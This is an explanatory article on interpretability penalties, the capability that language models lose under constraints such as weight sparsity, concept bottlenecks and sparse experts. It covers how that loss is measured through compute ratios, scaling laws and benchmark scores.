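# Interpretability penalties in pretraining loss and on downstream tasks

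## What an interpretability penalty is and how it is measured

An interpretability penalty is the capability a language model loses when its builders constrain it so that people can understand its computation. Large language models are neural networks with billions of learned weights, and the contribution of nearly all of them is unknown. Most interpretability research tries to explain a model after it has been trained. A smaller line of work restricts the weights, the architecture or the activations (the numbers that flow through the network as it processes text) during training to make the model easier to understand, which usually also makes it less capable. Researchers mostly report the penalty as the factor by which training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, has to grow before the more interpretable model predicts text as well as an ordinary one.

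Suppose a readable model needs ten times as much training compute as an ordinary model to predict text equally well, and a company wants to estimate how far behind it will be at writing software. If models that are equal at prediction are also equal at programming, the readable model will program like an ordinary model trained with a tenth of its compute, and people know a good deal about how those models behave. But the constraint might harm programming more or less than it harms prediction in general. The factor of ten would then be wrong for programming, and the company would have to measure programming directly to find the right one.

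### Loss, nats and perplexity

Language models learn by next-token prediction. A token is a word or a piece of one. Given all the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually follows. The pretraining loss is the average negative logarithm of that probability over text held out from training:

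$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

The loss is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms, and lower is better. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 1 has a loss of zero, and one that always gives it a probability of 1/20 has a loss of about 3.00 nats. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and equals the number of equally likely options that would give the same loss. A loss of 3.00 nats is a perplexity of 20.1, and a loss of 3.05 nats is a perplexity of 21.1.

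Losses are comparable only when they are measured on the same text, split into the same tokens. To compare models that split text differently, some teams report bits per byte, which is the total loss in base-2 logarithms divided by the length of the text in bytes. Diffusion language models fill in masked tokens across a passage instead of working strictly left to right, and their developers report an upper bound on the loss, so their figures are not directly comparable with those of ordinary models.

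### The constraints

Weight sparsity forces most of a network's weights to be zero, which leaves each neuron with only a few connections to trace. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this by keeping the largest entries of every weight matrix after each training step and zeroing the rest. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. The part of the network that handles a simple task, such as closing a Python string with the right quotation mark, was roughly 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model with similar loss, though sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times the compute. The paper plots a trade-off between capability and interpretability, with capability defined as pretraining loss.

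A concept bottleneck routes predictions through variables tied to named human concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest example here, Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model from the company Guide Labs. Just before the output layer, the model rebuilds its internal state as a sum of named concepts (from a library of over 33,000), further concepts it has learned without names, and a leftover term. Because the sum is exact, a reader can calculate how much each concept contributed to each predicted token. A strict bottleneck would discard the leftover term, which holds whatever the concepts don't cover. Guide Labs tried removing it in a smaller model, but capability fell so much that they kept it.

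Sparse expert designs build on the mixture-of-experts architecture, in which each token uses only a few of many sub-networks. Most developers adopt this architecture to save compute. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes variants designed to be easier to interpret. MoE-X forces sparse activations inside each expert, and MONET uses a very large number of tiny experts, each intended to represent one concept.

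The last method doesn't change the model's training. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that reconstructs a model's activations from a few active, more readable features. Researchers can substitute the reconstructed activations into the running model and measure how much worse it predicts. The opening example is close to a real case. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) found that this substitution raised GPT-4's loss to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

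Researchers disagree about whether an interpretability constraint has to reduce performance. Barbiero (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, reports interpretable language models that match equivalent opaque ones, and calls the trade-off an artefact of model design. Such a claim depends on which measures are used to compare the models, and measuring a penalty presents the same difficulty.

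### Compute penalties

The compute penalty is the constrained model's training compute divided by the compute an ordinary model needs for the same loss:

$$\text{compute penalty} = \frac{C_{\text{constrained}}}{C_{\text{ordinary}}(L)}$$

Here $L$ is the loss the constrained model reached. The denominator comes from a scaling law, a curve fitted to ordinary models of several sizes that gives loss as a function of compute. The task-specific compute penalty is the same ratio, but with the score on one task matched instead of the loss. A third kind of evidence, the equal-loss comparison, compares the task scores of two models that have different designs but the same pretraining loss. If the two models get the same score on a task, the loss-based and task-specific penalties are also the same for that task.

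Developers use the same calculation for decisions unrelated to interpretability. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company chose the training recipe for Beam, a 501-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. For each proposed change, the team trained a series of models of increasing size and computed the inverse of the penalty, which the report calls compute efficiency. A design with a tenfold penalty would score 0.1. The team found that a difference below 5% could be noise from the random seed or the data sample, and that models with fewer than half a billion active parameters gave little signal. It also rejected any change that hurt downstream evaluations, regardless of its compute efficiency.

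The ratio can also differ between kinds of text. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) compute it separately for each dataset, as the fraction of its training an ordinary model had completed when it had the same loss on that dataset. They built models with removable modules, each holding one topic. On a corpus of children's stories, one such model had a ratio of 0.99 on a topic it was meant to keep and 0.61 on one it was meant to lose. This difference is deliberate, and a constraint imposed for readability need not produce one, but it shows how much an average over all text could hide.

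### From nats to compute

Turning a loss gap into a compute penalty takes one assumption, the shape of the scaling law. The simplest shape is a power law, $L = aC^{-b}$. Madsen and colleagues fitted one to their ordinary left-to-right models and found $b = 0.060$. Suppose a constraint raises the loss from 3.00 to 3.05 nats. An ordinary model would suffer the same rise if its compute fell by a factor of

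$$\left(\frac{3.05}{3.00}\right)^{1/0.060} \approx 1.32$$

Closing even a gap of under 2% in loss takes about 1.3 times the compute, and ten times the compute lowers the loss by only 13%. If the readable model in the opening example has a loss of 3.00 nats, an ordinary model trained with the same compute would reach about 2.61.

The exponent affects the answer only moderately. It ranges from 0.053 to 0.072 across the four model families that Madsen and colleagues trained, and the answer falls from 1.37 to 1.26 over that range.

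The irreducible loss is more troublesome. Text is partly unpredictable, so no model can reach zero, and the usual remedy is to add a floor $E$ to the curve, $L = E + aC^{-b}$. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) identifies this floor with the entropy of natural text, and notes that progress slows as a model approaches it. The conversion then uses only the part of the loss above the floor:

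$$\left(\frac{3.05 - E}{3.00 - E}\right)^{1/b}$$

The table applies three versions of the curve to a gap of 0.05 nats, both at a loss of 3.00 nats and at 2.15 nats, the loss of a much better model.

| Assumed curve for ordinary models | Penalty, 3.00 to 3.05 nats | Penalty, 2.15 to 2.20 nats |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent 0.060, no floor | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Exponent 0.060, floor 1.857 | 2.0 | 13.8 |
| Exponent 0.157, floor 1.857 | 1.3 | 2.7 |

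The middle row is wrong because it combines an exponent and a floor from separate fits. The mistake is easy to make because Madsen and colleagues list the exponent of 0.060 beside the floor of 1.857 nats, but they fitted that exponent without a floor. A curve with a floor needs a larger exponent to pass through the same data. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) reports that leaving out the floor can easily understate exponents by more than a factor of two. The bottom row uses the exponent that makes the curve with a floor as steep at 3.00 nats as the curve without one.

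A comparison of the top and bottom rows shows that the choice of floor hardly affects the penalty near the point where the curves agree, but nearly doubles it far below that point. The floor is also poorly known. The 90% interval around 1.857 runs from about 1.52 to 1.93, and at 2.15 nats that range alone moves the penalty between 1.9 and 3.4. Within the range of models trained, researchers can avoid choosing a floor by drawing straight lines between the measured points, as *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) does. Extrapolating to larger models still requires choosing one.

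The same drift appears in *Universal scaling law* (2026), which gives the curve that Microsoft AI fitted for MAI-Base-2, a much larger model with 2.8 trillion parameters: $L = 0.696 + 0.428\,(C/10^{22})^{-0.177}$. On that curve, a loss increase of one part in sixty, the same proportion as from 3.00 to 3.05, is equivalent to cutting compute by a factor of about 1.3 at $10^{22}$ operations and about 1.5 at $10^{24}$. A compute penalty therefore has to be stated for a particular compute budget. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the gain from a better training method as a function of compute, because some methods help more at larger scale. A constraint could likewise hurt more at larger scale.

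### Why researchers report loss, and what benchmarks add

Despite these complications, loss is still the obvious thing to report. Every training run produces it with almost no extra computation. It falls smoothly, and it is informative even for models far too small to do anything useful. *Signal and Noise* (2025) compares the usual benchmark scores with bits per byte computed on the same benchmarks. For almost all tasks, bits per byte was less noisy and gave better forecasts of a 13-billion-parameter model from models with 1 billion parameters or fewer. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) found that small models' benchmark scores sometimes point in the wrong direction about larger models.

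What loss cannot supply is a statement about any particular ability. It averages over every token in the sample, commas included. Benchmarks test abilities one at a time, and four of them recur in this literature:

- MMLU asks exam questions in 57 subjects, from law to physics, with four options each. Random guessing scores 25%.
- HellaSwag asks for the most plausible ending to a short description of an everyday scene, again out of four, so chance is 25%.
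- GSM8K consists of school arithmetic word problems. The model must produce the number itself, and chance is close to zero.
- HumanEval asks for 164 short Python functions and runs tests on the code. Chance is zero.

The strongest current models have little room to improve on any of these tests, but interpretable models are small enough that their scores still differ.

On tasks where guessing earns points, the above-chance score (accuracy minus the accuracy of random guessing) is more informative than raw accuracy. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) reports 39.8% on MMLU for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, which is 14.8 points above chance. A five-point drop would erase about a third of that model's above-chance score, but only a twelfth of that of a model scoring 85%.

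Changing the training data can improve some benchmarks much more than others. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) compares models trained on raw web text with models trained on a filtered selection from it. At 7 billion parameters, filtering raised HellaSwag from 56.1% to 57.0% and MMLU from 27.4% to 52.8%, or from 2.4 to 27.8 points above chance. The gain from filtering was equivalent to multiplying training compute by 1.2 on HellaSwag, 5.7 on MMLU, and 10.2 on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. A change of data is probably the change most likely to favour some subjects over others, so these figures are weak evidence of how unevenly a readable architecture would affect benchmarks. They do show that a single compute ratio need not hold for every task.

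The 27.4% also shows that a benchmark can miss a penalty when the model's score is already near the minimum. Repeated runs at that size, on a different selection of the data, had a standard deviation of 1.1 points on MMLU, so the model trained on raw text scored barely above guessing. A constraint could hardly have lowered its score, however much it raised the loss. The same limit applies on GSM8K and HumanEval when a model solves almost none of the problems. This matters for readable models because Gao and colleagues note in their survey that researchers have tested most of these designs only at small or moderate scale, where a benchmark can show no penalty just because scores are already so low.

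## When a loss penalty should carry over to tasks

A loss-based compute penalty applies to every task if a model's score on each task depends only on its loss. The score on task $t$ is then $S_t = f_t(L)$, where $f_t$ rises whenever the loss $L$ falls. This function can differ between tasks but must be the same for every architecture. If a readable model needs ten times the compute of an ordinary model to reach loss $L$, it also needs ten times the compute to reach the score $f_t(L)$.

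### Score drops and compute penalties

Even when models share the same curves, the same rise in loss can lower scores more on some tasks than on others. A small rise $\Delta L$ lowers the score on task $t$ by about $|f_t'(L)|\,\Delta L$, and the slope $f_t'$ depends on the task. The table shows invented scores for three ordinary models and two readable ones.

| Model | Training compute | Loss | Trivia | Algebra |
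|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, small | 1 | 2.64 | 34% | 4% |
| Ordinary, medium | 10 | 2.30 | 40% | 10% |
| Ordinary, large | 100 | 2.00 | 46% | 40% |
| Readable model A | 100 | 2.30 | 40% | 10% |
| Readable model B | 100 | 2.30 | 34% | 10% |

The large ordinary model had the same data and compute as both readable models, but no constraint. Model A scores 6 points below it on trivia and 30 below it on algebra. The medium ordinary model matches A on both tasks with a tenth of the compute, so A's penalty is 10 on both, and its larger drop on algebra is not a sign of special damage to algebra. Model B scores 12 points below the large model on trivia and 30 below it on algebra. The small ordinary model matches B's trivia score with a hundredth of the compute, and the medium model matches its algebra score with a tenth, so B's penalty is 100 on trivia and 10 on algebra. B's constraint therefore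 does more damage to trivia, even though B loses fewer points there.

Unequal drops across tasks are therefore not evidence that the penalty depends on the task. Evidence would be readable models following a different loss-to-score curve from ordinary models, and checking for this requires the scores of ordinary models at several losses.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same English and Chinese text. On each of 12 benchmarks, models of different sizes followed the same curve of score against loss. Scores on HellaSwag improved from the start, while scores on MMLU and GSM8K stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. Because all the models had the same ordinary architecture, this result doesn't show whether an interpretable architecture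 would follow the same curves.

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) call the stronger condition perplexity–capability correspondence. It means that when the training data stay fixed, capability depends only on loss, not on architecture. They rely on it to choose between architectures by how efficiently each reaches a given loss. One test across architectures, *LLMs on the Line* (2025), found that architecture had little effect on the relation between training loss and task loss, while the training data had a large effect. Lourie and colleagues still recommend checking the condition for each new design. Their own check compared two positions for a transformer's normalization layers and found that all the models followed a common trend. Moving a normalization layer is a much smaller change than setting 999 of every 1,000 weights to zero, so this check only weakly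 supports applying the condition to readable models.

### What an average over tokens can hide

The loss gives every token equal weight, and few tokens carry the difficulty of a task. Suppose a constraint leaves 99% of tokens unaffected, and on the other 1% it lowers the probability of the correct token from 0.74 to 0.10. The loss on those tokens rises from 0.30 to 2.30 nats. The average rises by only

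$$\Delta L = 0.01 \times 2.00 = 0.02 \text{ nats},$$

say from 3.00 to 3.02. On a power law with an exponent of 0.060 and no floor, that is a compute penalty of about 1.12. An ordinary model trained with 1.12 times less compute would have the same average loss, but if its rise were spread evenly, the probability on the difficult tokens would fall only from 0.74 to 0.73. An answer that needs three such tokens would have a probability of nearly 40% in the ordinary model and 0.1% in the constrained one.

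Ordinary models can still share a curve because their losses on different kinds of text tend to fall together. Du and colleagues found that the loss on their mixed corpus, four parts English to one part Chinese, predicted scores in both languages, and they infer that models learn the two at a similar pace. The average loss becomes misleading only if a constraint breaks this pattern.

A change of architecture can concentrate a loss penalty on a small share of tokens. Most language models use attention, which lets each position look up any earlier position in the text. *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) compared attention models with models that need less compute and mix nearby and distant tokens through filters that are the same for every input. Tokens that a model can predict by recalling a phrase from earlier in the passage, such as a surname that has already followed the same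 first name, made up 6.4% of the total but accounted for 82% of the average gap between the architectures. At about 360 million parameters, the attention model and a filter-based model called Hyena differed by 0.06 nats overall, 0.65 nats on the recall tokens and 0.02 nats on the rest. The attention model typically gave the correct recall token a probability of about 0.51, and Hyena about 0.26. Even a Hyena model with 1.4 billion parameters predicted these tokens less well than an attention model with 70 million.

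Another measurement suggests that such concentration is common. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites work by Fang and colleagues in which 9% of tokens counted as "key". Perplexity on those tokens correlated with task performance at about −0.96, while perplexity on the other 91% had almost no correlation with it.

The average can mislead about whole answers too. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, analyse a common procedure in which a model produces $N$ answers and a checker keeps the best. For an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, let

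$$X = \log\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{model}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The mean of $X$ is the model's excess loss, summed over the answer. Success within $N$ attempts depends instead on how often $X$ exceeds $\log N$, since an answer that the model makes more than $N$ times too rare will probably not turn up. The two quantities are related by

$$P(X \ge \log N) \le \frac{\text{mean of } X}{\log (N/e)}.$$

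An excess of 0.05 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a 200-token answer. With 100 attempts, the right-hand side of the inequality is then about 2.8, which is above 1 and so doesn't limit a probability. In the paper's experiment on a graph-reasoning task, the mean kept improving during training while the tail sometimes got worse. The tail was still much better than the inequality requires, and it didn't get worse as the answers got longer. So a small loss gap can't guarantee good long answers, but ordinary training seems to produce better ones than the inequality requires.

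### Equal loss with different functions

Two models can also reach the same loss by computing different things. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) generated text from an artificial grammar, so they knew the lowest possible loss, 3.196 nats. They trained a 235-million-parameter transformer to fill in masked words, and a second one with an added objective meant to make it less useful for later tasks. The losses were almost the same, at 3.204 and 3.206. They then trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activations to identify a hidden grammatical category. It was right 89.9% of the time with the first model and 83.1% with the second. A lookup table of the exact probabilities has the lowest possible loss, but the classifier was right only 71.2% of the time when it used the table instead of activations.

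Their explanation is flatness, meaning how little the loss changes when the weights change slightly. The noise in standard training tends to move a model towards flatter solutions, and in these experiments the flatter solutions transferred better. They illustrate this with strings of matching brackets. One network fills in a missing bracket by counting opening and closing brackets, and another by memorising with random features. Both can predict perfectly, but only what the counting network has learned helps with new strings. An interpretability constraint changes which solutions training can reach, so it could favour solutions that transfer well or ones that don't.

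The lookup-table result has limited bearing on benchmarks. Most benchmarks prompt the model and use its output probabilities, and two models with identical probabilities for every text would give identical answers. Models with equal *average* loss can still differ in their probabilities on the texts in a benchmark, so the averaging problem still applies. Even if the probabilities are identical, differences in the activations matter when developers train a model further, as they do with nearly every commercial model.

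These experiments used artificial data and models close to the minimum loss, but similar cases occur elsewhere. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared language models that differed only in weight decay, a training rule that shrinks the weights. Some models had similar losses but performed differently on downstream tasks, and in some groups a model with a lower loss did worse on them.

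The clearest example is in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025). They trained 24-layer models with a billion parameters, some with an extra term in the training objective that pushed successive blocks of layers to have similar weights. With blocks of four layers, perplexity was 7.38, against 7.40 for the standard model. The score on arithmetic word problems rose from 29.3% to 36.4%, while the score on factual questions answered from memory rose only from 11.2% to 12.5%. Other settings of the extra term raised the word-problem score by 1.7 to 3.5 points, so the size of the effect is uncertain, though it was positive each time. *On the Inductive Bias of Stacking Towards Improving Reasoning* (2024) found the same pattern in models that grow during training by duplicating layers. At equal loss, they did better than standard models on word problems and on questions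 about a supplied text. A restriction on weights can evidently change some abilities while barely changing the average loss.

### What a constraint removes

A constraint is most likely to affect tasks unevenly when it removes a resource that some tasks need more than others. One candidate is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the text that the network represents as a direction in its activations. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the networks kept all five, as directions arranged in a pentagon. These directions overlap, so an active feature looks like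 slight activity in others, but rare features are seldom active together. Superposition is efficient, but it makes neurons hard to interpret because a single neuron then responds to several unrelated features. Designs that make neurons easier to interpret therefore tend to limit superposition.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, calculate what a network loses without superposition. In their toy model, where the loss is a squared error, a network with little superposition represents the most frequent features well and ignores the others. Its loss is then

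$$L \approx \langle v^2 \rangle \sum_{i\ \text{dropped}} p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the frequency of feature $i$ and $\langle v^2\rangle$ is the average squared strength of an active feature. If 10,000 features have frequencies inversely proportional to their rank, the rarer half account for only 7% of all occurrences. Dropping 5,000 features would thus add little to the loss, and would ruin any question that depends on one of them.

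With strong superposition, a network represents every feature, and the loss comes from overlap between features, which shrinks in inverse proportion to the network's width. Liu, Liu and Gore found signs of strong superposition in four families of open language models. A smaller ordinary model would represent every feature a little less clearly, whereas a model without superposition would lose rare features entirely, and the two could have the same average loss. Readable models might therefore have a different relationship between loss and task performance. A strict concept bottleneck might act like the model without superposition, since it discards whatever its list of concepts doesn't cover.

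The contrast may be less sharp in very small models. *Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) found that toy networks below a critical width drop features on their own, starting with the rarest. This width grows roughly as $\bar{E}\log(n/\bar{E})$, where $n$ is the number of features and $\bar{E}$ is the average number active at once. For 10,000 features with 50 active, the expression gives about 265 dimensions, up to a constant factor. If language models behave the same way, a readable model might show no special weakness on rare facts when compared with a very small ordinary model, because both would have lost them.

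Facts also take up space in the weights. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimates that models store 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gathers estimates between 2 and 4. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) found that the number of facts stored in small trained models grew in proportion to their parameters. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) relates factual recall to model size and topic frequency. Weight sparsity leaves fewer usable parameters, so it should reduce storage. It is hard to say from these figures by how much, because the choice of which weights are nonzero can also hold information.

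Reasoning seems to depend more on computation per token, especially on how many layers the model applies in sequence. Saunshi and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add eight three-digit numbers, and it was right 0.1% of the time. The same layer applied twelve times in a row, with no extra parameters, was right 99.9% of the time. They also compared language models that ran 12 layers twice with models that had 24 different layers. With looping, perplexity worsened from 7.40 to 7.90 and factual recall fell from 11.2% to 9.3%, but the score on word problems rose from 29.3% to 34.3%. Looping reduces storage but keeps the depth. A readable design could keep the storage but reduce the effective depth, because if each neuron has only a few connections, a function that an ordinary model computes in one layer might take several. Reasoning would then suffer more than we would expect from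 the loss.

Because the loss is an average, a readable model that predicts some tokens worse than an ordinary model of equal loss has to predict others better. Each mechanism therefore predicts task-specific penalties on both sides of the loss-based one:

| What the constraint reduces | Factual recall | In-context copying | Multi-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All abilities together, along shared curves | Equal to loss-based penalty | Equal | Equal |
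| Storage of rare features and facts | Higher, most of all for obscure facts | Lower | Lower, if the prompt supplies the facts |
| Lookup of earlier text | Lower | Higher | Higher, if the steps refer back to the text |
| Computation per token | Lower | Lower, given the few layers copying needs | Higher |

Real constraints may well combine these effects. The weight-sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues have mostly zeros in every weight matrix, including the attention matrices, so they could lose storage, lookup and effective depth at once. The effects might then partly cancel, and the penalty could look even across tasks for reasons unrelated to the one-curve argument.

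### Thresholds and all-or-nothing scoring

Even a shared curve is hard to use where it is flat. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The MMLU curve of Du and colleagues shows this pattern, with scores near chance (25%) at any loss above 2.2. On the flat part, the task-specific penalty is undefined, because ordinary models with widely different compute all get the same score. A constraint that raises the loss from just below 2.2 to just above it removes all of the model's above-chance score. Both cases are consistent with the one-curve argument, as long as the scores of readable and ordinary models start to rise at the same loss.

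Some of these jumps come from the scoring. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, point out that if an answer counts only when all $k$ of its tokens are right, and the model gets each one right with probability $p$, accuracy is about $p^k$. This treats errors as independent, which they are not, but it works as an approximation. Suppose a constraint lowers $p$ from 0.95 to 0.90, a rise of 0.054 nats in the loss on those tokens. Accuracy on one-token answers falls by 5 points. On ten-token answers it falls by 25 points, from 60% to 35%, and on fifty-token answers by only 7, from 7.7% to 0.5%. The change in the model is the same in all three cases. (Errors also compound over the many steps of an agentic task, where the model may have a chance to correct them.)

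Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. The apparent jumps disappeared when they counted wrong digits instead of requiring a perfect answer, and with enough test questions even the smaller models scored above chance. In a collection of published claims of emergence, more than 92% involved one of two all-or-nothing scores. However, Du and colleagues still found a threshold when they rescored MMLU and a similar Chinese exam using a continuous measure, the probability of the correct option. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also concludes that smoother measures remove some jumps but not others.

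Smoother measures can still help researchers compare readable models that are too weak to solve any problems. For GSM8K and HumanEval, *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) replaces accuracy with bits per byte on the correct answer, and finds that models of several sizes, trained with different ways of stretching limited data, all fall on one curve. This is less surprising than it would be for accuracy, because bits per byte is itself a prediction loss. It also gives partial credit to a program with one wrong token, even though that program may not run.

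## Interpretable models trained from scratch against ordinary ones

Researchers need pretraining losses and task scores for both an interpretable model and a matched model trained without the constraint to tell whether the constraint harms some abilities more than others. Few experiments report all of these. Work on weight-sparse transformers and several related designs reports loss but doesn't compare task scores. The most carefully matched comparison of task scores, for a mixture-of-experts design called MONET, doesn't report losses. MONET's results are consistent with a modest penalty of about the same size on every benchmark, but they are too noisy to rule out moderate differences between benchmarks, all of which are multiple choice.

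### The cost of weight sparsity

The weight-sparse models of Gao and colleagues are small transformers in the style of GPT-2. After each training step, all but the largest weights in each matrix are set to zero, which leaves every matrix with the same fraction of nonzero weights. The network starts out dense, and this fraction shrinks to as little as one in a thousand over the first half of training, or longer for the largest and sparsest models. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again because the optimizer still computes an update for every position in the matrix. The models also have a milder limit on activations, which allows about one in four to be nonzero.

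Two OpenAI models from the GPT-4 family wrote the training text, 35 billion tokens of Python code. Ten billion of those tokens are deliberately simple and repetitive.

To measure readability, the researchers wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two continuations of a piece of code. One task is to close a string with the right quotation mark. Another is to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, because the code continues with `.add` for a set and `+=` for a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or group of components, that can do the task while every other component is frozen at its average activation. The target loss was 0.15 nats, which is a probability of about 0.86 for the right option. The 16-fold difference in circuit size between sparse and ordinary models comes from this search.

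The procedure brings both models to the same task loss and lets only the size of the circuit vary, so these tasks can't test ability.

The 100- to 1,000-fold compute penalty is therefore based only on pretraining loss. It applies to both training and running the models. If the exponent of 0.060 that Madsen and colleagues fitted on other text also held for Python code, a sparse model's loss would be about 1.3 to 1.5 times that of an ordinary model with the same compute.

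Part of this overhead is unrelated to ability. Graphics processors get most of their speed from units that multiply solid blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second with these units and about 60 trillion without them. The units can't skip scattered zeros, so the processor must either multiply the zeros too or use the slower method. Training also requires extra computation, because the code has to calculate updates for the zero weights to decide which weights to keep. Gao and colleagues argue that even specialised hardware could not make irregular sparsity as efficient as dense multiplication.

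This overhead would raise the compute penalty by the same factor on every task. Only the rest of the penalty, the ability lost per useful operation, could differ between tasks. The range of 100 to 1,000 doesn't separate the overhead from this loss of ability.

The penalty also depends on how readable the model has to be. With the total number of weights fixed, a sparser model has smaller circuits but a worse loss. Enlarging the matrices while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant improves both. Training on more text improves the loss but generally makes the circuits larger. So a developer could lower the apparent penalty by accepting a less readable model. Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, so nobody knows what the penalty would be at commercial scale.

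### Whether sparse models find the same things hard

An average loss can hide damage to a small share of tokens. In an appendix experiment, Gao and colleagues compared the losses of sparse and ordinary models token by token and found them strongly correlated, about as strongly as the losses of two ordinary models that started from different random seeds. The tokens that are hard for one kind of model are mostly hard for the other.

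This is good evidence against a wholesale reshuffling, in which the sparse model would be much better at some kinds of code and much worse at others. It is weak evidence against concentrated damage. Suppose the losses of an ordinary model on individual tokens have a standard deviation of 2 nats, and a constraint adds 2 nats on a random 1% of tokens and nothing elsewhere. The correlation between the two sets of losses is then

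$$r = \frac{2}{\sqrt{2^2 + 0.01 \times 0.99 \times 2^2}} \approx 0.995.$$

Two ordinary models trained with different seeds probably differ by more than that, so the check would miss the damage. But damage of this size could ruin any answer that depends on a few of the affected tokens.

Another result comes closer to testing a particular skill, counting nested brackets. The sparse model's circuit for this task averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text so far. The researchers reasoned that a long list would dilute the average, and the full sparse model did fail on long lists. Ordinary models of similar capability failed in the same way. This suggests that the two kinds of model had learned similar methods, at least for this task, which the researchers chose because its circuit looked simple.

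Loss may also understate the sparse models' penalty on difficult tasks. These models contain a dense table of about 4.2 million entries, one for every pair of tokens, which adjusts each prediction using only the most recent token. Gao and colleagues added the table so that the sparse weights wouldn't have to memorise which tokens tend to follow which, and it improved the loss. Knowing common pairs of tokens is unlikely to help much with a programming problem. If a sparse model relies more on such pairs than an ordinary model with the same loss, it must be worse at the other predictions, and its penalty on difficult tasks would be larger than the penalty measured by loss. The token-by-token correlation makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

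Later work has mostly examined how much the compute used to train these models improves their readability. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set single weights to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule describing those places, such as "after a verb of speech". They counted a weight as interpretable if its rule reliably predicted where the weight mattered in new text. About 15% of the nonzero weights in a model from Gao and colleagues met this criterion, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, a small ordinary model.

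The same experiment included a matched pair that Drori (2026) had trained on simple stories. In the sparse model, 9.6% of the nonzero weights passed, compared with 1.5% in the ordinary one. Drori's sparse model keeps a dense output layer, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that this recovers some of the capability lost with full sparsity. A task comparison needs a matched pair like this, although models trained only on simple stories could be tested on few of the usual benchmarks.

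### Designs with a small loss penalty

Other constraints cost far less than weight sparsity when researchers measure them by loss. Three of them restrict different parts of the network.

Softmax linear units, which Elhage and colleagues introduced in a second 2022 paper, replace the function that turns a neuron's input into its activation. The new function multiplies each input by its softmax across the layer,

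$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \text{softmax}(x),$$

so a strongly active neuron suppresses the others, and features have less room to share neurons. Later authors disagree about the price. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe the method as making more neurons respond to a single concept without sacrificing language-modelling performance. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, cite it as an example of a design that compromises performance.

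Backpack models, from Hewitt and colleagues (2023), constrain the output instead. Each word in the vocabulary has several fixed vectors, one for each of its senses, according to the survey of intrinsic interpretability by Gao and colleagues. To predict the next word, the model adds up the sense vectors of the words so far, weighted by context, so a reader can see how much each sense of each word contributed. A Backpack with 170 million parameters matched the loss of a GPT-2 model with 124 million, a ratio of about 1.4.

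Yang and colleagues propose MoE-X, which combines sparse activations inside each expert with a router that sends each token to the experts likely to have the fewest active neurons. They first compared it with other designs on chess. Every model had the same number of active parameters, read games in standard notation and predicted the next character. Because the position on the board is known, they could check whether single neurons detected properties of the position. They called the average quality of the best detectors "coverage".

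| Model | Validation loss on chess | Coverage (higher is more readable) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, GPT-2 style | 0.213 | 0.356 |
| Softmax linear units | 0.216 | 0.306 |
| MONET, horizontal variant | 0.210 | 0.312 |
| MONET, vertical variant | 0.212 | 0.283 |
| Switch Transformer (ordinary mixture-of-experts) | 0.212 | 0.424 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 |

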